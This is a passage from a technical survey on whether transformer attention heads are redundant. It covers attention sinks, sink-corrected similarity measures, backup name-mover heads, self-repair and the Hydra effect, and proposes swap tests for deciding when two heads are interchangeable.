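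In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of value vectors in several models and found that the first token's was consistently near zero. Setting it to exactly zero hardly affected performance. However, deleting the first few tokens from the cache makes a model's performance collapse. Heads can still place surplus attention on the first token when its value is zero, but deleting the token shifts that attention to tokens whose values affect the output.

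*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this explanation for an artificial task in which the model should act only where a trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must give nearly all its attention to the start token at every position without a trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink.

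### Two heads that share only a sink

Consider again the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.99$$

If we drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. Nearly all of the original similarity came from attention to the first token, which contributes almost nothing.

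Suppose two heads each give the first token a share $s$ of their attention and put the rest on one other token, a different one for each head. Their cosine similarity is $s^2/(s^2+(1-s)^2)$, the share of attention they place on the same tokens is $s$, and their Jensen-Shannon distance is $\sqrt{1-s}$.

| Attention on the first token | Cosine similarity | Attention on the same tokens | Jensen-Shannon distance |
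|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

This is the chance level for heads that share only the sink, and the chance level for cosine similarity can be even higher. If two heads each put 46.7% of their attention on the sink and spread the rest evenly over 50 tokens that the other does not attend to, their cosine similarity is 0.97.

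The clusters in CHAI, where correlations between LLaMA-7B heads exceeded 0.95, should be checked for the effect of attention to the first token. On a long text, correlation is nearly the same as cosine, so two heads with nothing else in common pass 0.95 once each gives the first token a little over 81% of its attention. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which several heads concentrate on the first token, but they don't show whether this explains the 28-head cluster. They also test whether one head's attention can be substituted for another's. This is more demanding than a correlation, but two idle heads would pass it too, because changing the attention of a head that writes almost nothing has little effect.

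Clark and colleagues found that early heads in BERT often attend to the start token, middle heads to the separator, and deep heads to periods and commas. The row-by-row distances of Bian and colleagues divide BERT's layers in roughly the same way, into 1 to 4, 5 to 10 and 11 to 12, so some of those groups may also reflect a shared sink more than a shared function.

### Correcting for the sink

Fu and colleagues' formula for a head's output shows how to correct for this. If the first token, numbered 0, has a value near zero, then

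$$h_i \approx (1 - A_{i0})\; W_O \sum_{j \neq 0} \tilde A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i0}}$$

The rescaled weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ determine which tokens the head reads, and the factor $1 - A_{i0}$ sets how strongly the head writes. A sink-corrected similarity compares the rescaled weights.

The correction can also raise a score. The rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0) have a cosine of only 0.35, but after the correction they are identical. Both heads read the second token, but one writes eight times as strongly if their values are equal. So it makes sense to report the gates alongside the corrected score. It also makes sense to give less weight to rows where the gates are nearly closed, because two heads that give the first token 99.9% of their attention and put the remaining 0.1% on different tokens have a corrected similarity of 0, although both are nearly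 inactive.

Few comparisons of heads include such a correction. *ProxyAttn* did, and still found considerable overlap between Llama's heads. The correction assumes that the first token carries no information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process images and text, cites an analysis arguing that the sink holds global information that influences what the model writes. If that is right, dropping the first token would discard part of what these heads do.

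Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights can add up to less than one, and Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate.

### Weighting attention by the size of what it moves

Dropping the first token requires knowing which tokens are sinks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that doesn't. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it moves:

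$$N_{ij} = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert$$

A large attention weight on a short vector can contribute less to a head's output than a small weight on a long one. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as full attention to a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences. The start token, the separator, periods and commas received large attention weights, but their weighted contributions were generally small. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so large weights were largely cancelled by short vectors, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also have shorter vectors in BERT. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector and at only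 0.06 with the attention it received. Two heads that both attend to "the" may therefore have less in common than their attention patterns do.

They didn't compare heads, but the effect on such a comparison is easy to calculate. For the pair (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), suppose the first token's vector has length 0.05 and the other two have length 1. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives (0.045, 0.1, 0) and (0.045, 0, 0.1), which lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0.17.

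Weighting attention by vector length can also separate heads that don't use a sink. If two heads both divide their attention equally between two tokens, their attention patterns are identical. But if the first head's vectors have lengths 10 and 1 and the second's have lengths 1 and 10, the weighted rows are (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5), with a cosine similarity of 0.20. Heads with matching weighted patterns can still write unrelated vectors, because the weighting doesn't account for their direction.

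### Why random heads are a weak baseline

Bhojanapalli and colleagues argued that similarity between heads comes from training by proving that random heads are dissimilar. Give two heads independent random query and key matrices whose entries average zero, and let them read the same text. Their scores before the softmax, $s_{ij}$ and $s'_{ij}$, then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_{ij} - s'_{ij})^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_{ij}^2\big]$$

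Expanding the square shows why. The cross term $-2\,\mathbb{E}[s_{ij}s'_{ij}]$ is zero because the heads are independent and each score averages zero, so two equal terms remain.

The lemma doesn't cover attention after the softmax, which is what people compare. If one head's scores for three tokens are (0.1, 0, −0.1) and another's are the exact opposite, (−0.1, 0, 0.1), their attention rows are about (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.33, 0.37). These rows have a cosine of 0.99. Random heads with small scores all attend almost evenly, so their attention patterns look very similar.

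Even with a baseline computed after the softmax, random heads would be the wrong comparison for most purposes. Trained heads share sinks, a preference for nearby tokens and a residual stream with a few dominant directions, so two heads with different functions can still be more similar than random heads. A score above the random baseline shows that training produced the similarity, but not that the heads have the same function. The random-subspace reference for weights has the same limitation. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' other control, a model trained on random data, is better, but it may not have developed the same shared features.

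A stricter baseline compares one head's pattern on one text with another head's pattern on a different text of the same length. Write $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the two heads' attention to position $j$ from some fixed position, and $\bar a_j$ and $\bar b_j$ for their averages over many texts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j a_j b_j\Big] = \sum_j \bar a_j \bar b_j + \sum_j \text{cov}(a_j, b_j)$$

The first term on the right is the value we would get by comparing the heads on mismatched texts. Only the second term reflects how similarly they respond to a text's content. Suppose two heads always give the first token a weight of 0.8 and put the other 0.2 on a token that depends on the text. The left side is 0.64 if they never choose the same token and 0.68 if they always do, so agreement on content raises it by at most 0.04. BERT's redundancy matrix barely changed on random tokens, so it probably reflects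 the first term to a large extent.

### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

Some heads seem to respond very little to content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, the January 2026 paper on sink heads, shows four types of pattern in Gemma-3-4B: attention to the first token, attention from each token to itself, broad and even attention (mostly in the lower layers), and irregular sparse attention. The first two types cover most heads. The researchers checked only by eye whether heads keep their type on different inputs, but they measured how attention to the first token changes with text length. It falls as texts get longer, but least in heads that give the first token 80% or more of their attention on average.

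If a head has the same attention pattern on every text, a stored table of weights could replace its queries and keys. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested this replacement in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention with its average over a set of texts, froze the model, and trained a small classifier on the model's vectors for each of six tasks. Replacing every pattern lowered scores by 8% on average, with larger drops in stronger models, while replacing half of them made little or no difference. In RoBERTa-base, about 40% of the averaged patterns put most of their weight on the start and separator tokens.

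The 8% is less impressive because the tasks weren't very demanding. RoBERTa-base scored 0.91 on SST-2 with its own attention, 0.87 with fixed patterns, and 0.80 with every head switched off. On CoLA, the grammar task, fixed patterns lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.31.

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (September 2026), Li, Tai and colleagues ran a harder test on models that generate text. They paused the training of a 144-head model halfway and measured how much each head's attention varied between texts. They then fixed each of the least variable heads to its average attention pattern and continued training everything else, including the fixed heads' values.

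| Treatment of the least variable heads | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% fixed halfway through training | 0.8% |
| 50% fixed halfway through training | 2.5% |
| 25% fixed after training | 8.2% |

Most of the success at the halfway point depends on later training, which gives the rest of the model time to adapt. In Qwen3-4B, however, fixing 10% of the heads with no further training lowered accuracy on five tasks by only 0.37 percentage points on average. A limited number of heads in a finished model can therefore work without input-dependent attention.

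Surprisingly, the fixed heads in the smaller model gave the first token only 0.02% of their attention and spread the rest widely, so they weren't sink heads. This is another way heads can be similar without sharing a function, because two heads that both attend broadly to everything will match closely on any text.

Such heads can still be useful. Perplexity rose by 3.0% when Li and colleagues removed the least variable half of the heads, and by 2.5% when they fixed those heads' attention instead. After brief training on a memory task, models with fixed heads recalled values from longer lists of key-value pairs than models with those heads pruned. A head with a fixed pattern still moves value vectors that depend on the text, so a match between two such patterns shows only that neither head selects tokens by content.

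Li and colleagues also tested whether fixing a head's attention does less damage when another head in the layer resembles it. For each head, they measured the damage from fixing its attention alone and the highest cosine similarity between its output and that of any other head in the layer. The rank correlation between the two was about −0.01, compared with 0.72 between damage and the head's own variability. In this model at least, a head's predictability is separate from its resemblance to other heads in the layer.

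### A shared sink is still redundant computation

For someone who wants a faster model, it doesn't matter whether 20 heads attend to the first token because they are duplicates or because they are all inactive. The model computes 20 sets of scores either way. Fu and colleagues found support for this when they averaged each head's gate over many tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads had high averages and many had very low ones. The averages were just as uneven in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next, so removing the first-token sink doesn't make inactive heads active.

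*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tested how much of this computation a model can do without. The researchers scored each head by the average attention it gives the first token on MMLU questions. Switching off any one high-scoring head hardly changed MMLU accuracy. They then switched off the highest-scoring eighth of the heads together, with no further training. The table gives scores before and after, in percent.

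| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K (school math) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

On multiple-choice questions, the heads appear unnecessary. On math, removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's score by nearly two thirds, although removing heads by the size of their weights or activations lowered it even more. Small errors may add up when a model writes out a long solution. It is also possible that some heads are inactive on MMLU questions but active on math. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but to many different tokens on code.

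Skipping idle heads therefore requires knowing when they are idle, and finding out costs almost as much as running them. In ordinary attention, the gate at position $i$ equals

$$1 - A_{i0} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j\neq 0} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i0}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so a head has to score every earlier token before its gate is known. A method can save that work only by predicting the gate, for example from the opening tokens of a request, or by fixing a head's attention in advance. The savings from fixing have been modest so far. With a quarter of the heads fixed, Li and colleagues' smaller model trained about 6% faster per step. Fu and colleagues instead tried to make idle heads useful, by adding a penalty during training when the gates in a layer are very unequal. They report that this improved models of up to 2 billion parameters.

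## What removing or swapping heads shows about interchangeability

A similarity score describes two heads while the model runs normally. Testing whether one could replace the other requires changing the model, and researchers disagree about which changes answer the question. Pruning followed by fine-tuning lets the remaining heads learn new functions, and making heads share an attention pattern leaves each with its own values. Changing one pair of heads in a trained model avoids both problems.

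### Four tests on a pair of heads

Call the heads $a$ and $b$, and let the harm $D$ be the rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) on a set of texts. The four tests are:

- remove $a$, which does harm $D(a)$;
- remove $b$, which does harm $D(b)$;
- remove both, which does harm $D(a,b)$;
- put $a$'s output in $b$'s place, rescaled to the average length of the output it replaces, while $a$ itself keeps writing as usual.

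The rescaling allows for heads that write the same vectors at different strengths. The three removals combine into the interaction:

$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b)$$

The interaction between two heads is the harm from removing both minus the sum of the harms from removing each alone. If it is positive, each head may compensate when the other is removed. If it is zero, the harms add up. It is negative when one head depends on the other, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, because removing either one already disables the function they perform together.

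Suppose a model chooses between two names, and let the margin $m$ be the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. If heads $a$ and $b$ each add 2 to the margin and the rest of the model adds nothing, the loss is 0.018 with both heads, 0.127 with one and 0.693 with neither. Removing one head raises the loss by 0.109 and removing both raises it by 0.675, so the interaction is $0.675 - 0.109 - 0.109 = 0.457$.

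Removing both heads does about six times as much harm as removing one. Two copies that compensate for each other could produce exactly these numbers, but so could two heads that follow different rules, because the calculation uses only what each head adds to the margin. For example, head $a$ might copy the name that the sentence mentions once, while head $b$ copies whichever name comes first. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both copy "Mary".

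The two heads don't interact when measured on the margin, since removing either one lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4. The interaction in the loss comes entirely from the shape of the loss function, which is nearly flat when the margin is large and positive and steep when it is low. The interaction therefore also depends on the rest of the model. If the other parts add 6 to the margin, the same two heads have an interaction of 0.002, and if the other parts subtract 2, it is 0.87.

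A swap can distinguish these heads if the texts vary. With the first two names reversed, head $a$ still copies "Mary" and adds 2 to the margin, but head $b$ now copies "John" and subtracts 2, so the margin is 0. Replacing $a$'s output with $b$'s lowers the margin to −4 and raises the loss from 0.69 to 4.02. The opposite swap raises the margin to 4 and improves the prediction. A swap test should therefore run in both directions and measure changes in predictions as well as harm.

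Here are four invented pairs of heads on the original sentence. In every row except the last, the two heads together add 4 to the margin.

| Pair | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both | Interaction | Put $a$'s output in $b$'s place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.675 | 0.457 | No harm on any text |
| Different rules, same answer | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.675 | 0.457 | No harm here, but different predictions elsewhere |
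| $a$ supplies information to $b$ | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | −0.675 | Harm |
| Both idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No harm |

Idle heads pass the swap test, so a successful swap is informative only if removing the head does harm. Testing heads in pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three heads is enough for a job, removing one or two of them does no harm, so every pairwise interaction is zero and the redundancy appears only when all three are removed.

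### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In these examples, removing one head either leaves the other's output unchanged or stops information from reaching it. Real models also contain heads that start doing a job when another head stops. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such heads while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 above the wrong one.

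Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, seemed to supply the answer. From the end of the sentence they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. When the researchers multiplied the vector for a name by the OV matrix of one of these heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

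The researchers then knocked out all three heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name to give. The margin fell by only 5%.

After the knockout, other heads were writing the name. The researchers picked the eight with the strongest direct influence on the answer and looked at what they had been doing in the intact model:

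- four closely resembled the name movers;
- two attended equally to both names and copied both;
- one attended more to the first "John" and copied it;
- one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Someone looking for duplicates by comparing attention would probably have found the first four and missed the rest.

Some of the recovery may come from heads other than the backups. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that later research explained part of the backup behavior through copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token the model already favors. With the name movers gone, there is less to suppress, so the margin recovers partly because some heads suppress less.

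Wang and colleagues also tested whether they had missed any heads. The 26 heads in their full explanation reach 87% of the model's margin when everything else is knocked out. If the explanation were complete, knocking out any of the 26 should affect the whole model and the 26-head version equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But when they searched step by step for the largest mismatch, they found sets for which the two versions differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes. Redundancy can therefore go unnoticed even when researchers remove each group of heads that seems to belong together.

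### How a backup head can be idle

A backup head can look unlike the head it replaces because that head is still running. Suppose a backup head in a later layer divides its attention between the first token, with a score of 3, and "Mary", with a score of 5. The softmax gives "Mary" 88% of the attention. Now suppose an earlier name mover's output changes the backup head's query, lowering the score for "Mary" to 1. The backup head then gives "Mary" only 12% and puts the rest on the first token, where it has little effect.

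If the name mover gives "Mary" 88% of its attention and the first token 12%, the cosine between its attention row and the backup head's is 0.27 in the intact model. When the name mover is removed, the backup head's attention becomes identical to what the name mover's was. The backup head's weights never changed, so comparing OV matrices could have found the match in advance.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also move names in the intact model on more general text, so they don't seem to work only when other heads are removed. When the backup heads receive the residual stream that the name movers read, they start moving names on the original task too. This is equivalent to zeroing every head and feed-forward layer in between, so something written in those layers seems to stop them from moving names on that task.

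One explanation is that each layer updates a guess held in the residual stream, reducing its remaining error. Several heads could then respond to the same signal that a name is needed, but once the earliest one responded, its output would keep the later ones from responding. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this when they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, and the head then contributed less. But other heads contributed more when treated the same way. The explanation also doesn't cover all heads, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind, though this is an informal observation.

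Only later layers can respond to a removal, so if two copies are in the same layer, removing one leaves the other's output unchanged. In the example with two heads that each add 2, removing one lowers the margin by the full 2. A search for compensating heads would therefore miss duplicates within a layer, where most similarity comparisons are made.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) measured how a model with 7 billion parameters compensates when an attention layer is removed. The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one whole layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

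A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the predicted token, without any help from later layers. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is removed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also takes away information that later layers use. In the examples shown, attention layer 20 contributed much more after an earlier layer was removed.

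After removals in the middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. But almost all of the compensation there came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the predicted token's score and lowered it less after the removal, so the 92% figure is the weakest evidence for backup heads. After removals in earlier layers, other attention layers accounted for more of the response. Since the researchers removed whole layers, the results don't show which heads were involved.

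The model was trained without dropout, so compensation can develop even when dropout doesn't force a model to keep spares. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup name movers, as Clark and colleagues had suspected it caused the look-alike heads in BERT.

### Self-repair when a single head is missing

Rushing and Nanda measured the same phenomenon for single heads on ordinary text. They worked with models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia (a set of research models) and Llama, and used up to a million tokens for each. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

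$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{score}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers had positive self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

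Part of this repair needs no other component to take over. Before computing scores, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it to a new scale $S'$, so everything else counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

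The effect of removing a head on the scale depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement was outputs from other text, 99% when it was the average output, and 100% when it was zeros. With zeros, removing a helpful head can even raise the score of the correct token. A change in the scale could therefore make two heads appear to compensate for each other, so an interaction test should avoid zeros or hold the scale fixed.

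Another part of the repair comes from later components that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. This counts as $0.7x$ of self-repair, though no other component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the feed-forward layers. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

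This kind of opposition may be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer writes more strongly. Removing a layer also removes the correction it would have caused, so the model seems to have repaired itself. The effect is absent in GPT-2, though, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

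Self-repair is evidence of interchangeability only when it comes from later heads contributing more. Rushing and Nanda's method can isolate this part because it splits self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later feed-forward layers and the change in scale. Even then, the later heads may be replacing the missing head's effect on one token's score by writing something quite different from what that head wrote.

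### Redundant heads for in-context learning

The clearest example of several backup heads in a row comes from an informal forum post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Here, Llama-3-8B had to continue a list of pairs such as (28, 59), (86, 175) and (13, 29), in which the second number is twice the first plus 3.

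To see where the model works out the rule, the experimenter copied the residual stream from a run with the examples into a run without them. The second run first showed signs of the rule at layer 12. The experimenter then removed heads in stages.

1. Removing all heads in layers 10 and 11 barely changed the model's answer. Heads in layer 13 became much more active, and copying now worked only from just before layer 14.
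2. Removing layer 13 as well activated heads in layer 15, and the point moved to layer 16.
3. Removing layer 15 still left the right answer. This time, copying the stream never transferred the rule. At some layers it transferred nearly the exact answer from the first run.

Each removal by itself would suggest that the missing heads were unimportant, although the shift in the copying point shows that they had been doing something. In the last step, the model still answered correctly but apparently used another method, so "redundant" here can mean that the model has a second way to get the answer rather than a second copy of the same head.

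The evidence is thin. The post covers one task in one model, gives no effect sizes, and removes whole layers of 32 heads. It doesn't show that any head in layer 13 writes what a head in layer 10 or 11 wrote.

### Heads that matter but don't transfer

The swap test replaces one head's output with another's. A related test keeps the same head but uses its output from a different prompt. If a head holds the instruction "add", inserting its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this on 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

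For each model and type of problem, Quirke found the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right answer on that type while least reducing it on others. He then removed every combination of the five, which gives the interaction for real heads. On Llama's digit problems, removing the heads one at a time reduced the log-probability by 0.177, 0.137, 0.119, 0.103 and 0.095, or 0.631 in total. Removing all five together reduced it by 0.545, so the interaction was −0.086. In five other sets of heads, across all three models, the joint reduction was between 76% and 95% of the sum of the individual reductions.

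These heads don't compensate for each other's removal and, if anything, depend on each other slightly. But the selection almost guarantees this result, because a head with a good backup does little damage when removed alone and so would not be selected. Finding duplicates this way would require choosing heads by their similarity and then measuring the interaction.

Next, Quirke tested whether simple classifiers could read the type of problem from the heads' outputs, and whether restoring a head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired the damage. Head 0.0 in Qwen passed the tests on problems such as adding hours to a time. Removing its set of five heads caused damage of 1.875 on these problems and at most 0.486 on other types, and restoring head 0.0's output on the prompt repaired 82% of its damage.

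He then inserted the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209. The corresponding rise was even larger, 1.338, when the inserted output came from a problem with the same operation as the target, so the output carried general information about the other prompt and nothing specific to adding.

| Head | Problems | Damage repaired by restoring it on the prompt | Effect of moving it to another problem |
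|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.0 | Times | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama 0.5 | Digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama 8.11 | Comparisons | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral 25.12 | Dates | 102% | +0.001 |

No head or set of heads that he tested this way transferred its operation cleanly. The full test covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems of each type.

These heads may still carry a reusable instruction despite the failures. Quirke checked the general approach with a direction already known to transfer a task. Adding it to Qwen's residual stream raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The subtraction problems also ask for something else, so the test may have been too hard for any head.

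The results still matter for claims about duplicates because two heads could both be necessary for a task, and a classifier could read the same information from both, without either being able to replace the other. The Qwen case also shows why a swap needs a control, since without one the rise of 1.209 would have been mistaken for a transferred operation.

### Different heads with the same function

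If dissimilar heads can do the same job, low similarity isn't evidence that heads have different functions. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with stories about objects in boxes. Each story describes what is in the boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), then changes the contents ("Put the watch into Box 1"). The model has to complete "Box 1 contains the".

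In CodeLlama-13B, one circuit of heads retrieves the peach and another retrieves the watch. Each circuit has four groups of heads. The earliest group, D, links an object to its box. The next two pass on the object's position, and the last attends to the object and raises its score. Group D has 10 heads in the peach circuit and 21 in the watch circuit, with hardly any in common.

To test whether the two groups do the same thing, they replaced the peach circuit's group D with the watch circuit's. They set every head outside this modified circuit to its average output at every token, then checked how often the peach was among the two most likely next tokens. Swapping group D worked better than swapping any other group, although the two D groups have few heads in common and work at different places in the text.

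The two circuits also use the same directions in the residual stream. Tang and colleagues searched for a small subspace that carries position information about the peach, and another for the watch. Either subspace worked about equally well for both objects. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model, three of the four groups could replace their counterparts, but group C worked better for one object than the other.

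Exchanging groups of heads gives good evidence that different heads can have the same function, but weaker evidence that any two particular heads are interchangeable. The groups were chosen for their role in a circuit, not for their similarity, and they differed in size. The incoming heads also kept reading their own inputs and writing their own outputs. The experiment therefore shows that another group can do the job, which is a weaker result than showing that one head's output can replace another's. An exchange shows substitution only if the circuit performs badly when the group is removed or replaced with random heads.

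### Which test bears on which claim

Removal and substitution answer different questions, and some disagreements about look-alike heads come from using a test of one claim as evidence for another.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One head can use another's attention | Share the attention pattern and keep each head's values | Whether the heads move the same information |
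| Two heads are duplicates | Swap whole outputs in both directions, on varied texts | Whether they differ on texts nobody tried |
| A later head can back up an earlier one | Remove the earlier head and measure the later one's output again | Whether the backup is equally good on other tasks |
| Two heads do different work | Remove each alone and compare which predictions get worse | How much of their work overlaps |
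| Neither head is needed | Remove both, without further training | Whether a third head covers for them |

Swapping whole outputs between heads is the most direct test of duplication, but researchers seem to have rarely run it on heads chosen for their similarity. Three experiments come closest. CHAI compared its clusters with random groups of heads, but only for shared attention. DirectShare copied queries, keys and values between similar heads but left each head's output matrix in place. Tang and colleagues let whole groups of heads replace others, but didn't choose the groups by similarity.

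A proper version would go as follows.

1. For each head $b$, find the most similar head $a$ in its layer by one of the usual measures, and set the scale on separate text.
2. Keep only heads whose removal does measurable harm, on texts where their job comes up. For heads that seem idle, remove any likely backups first.
3. Put the rescaled output of $a$ in $b$'s place, with the final scale held fixed, and measure the harm once with later layers free to respond and once with their outputs frozen.
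4. Repeat with a random head from the same layer, rescaled in the same way, as the control.

The result for each swap can be a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{swap})}{D(b)}$$

Suppose removing $b$ causes a harm of 0.109, replacing it with its most similar head causes a harm of 0.022, and replacing it with a random head causes a harm of 0.098. The similar head then recovers 80% and the random head 10%, which would be strong evidence that the similarity measure had found a near-duplicate. If the random head recovered 75%, the similar head's 80% would be very weak evidence.
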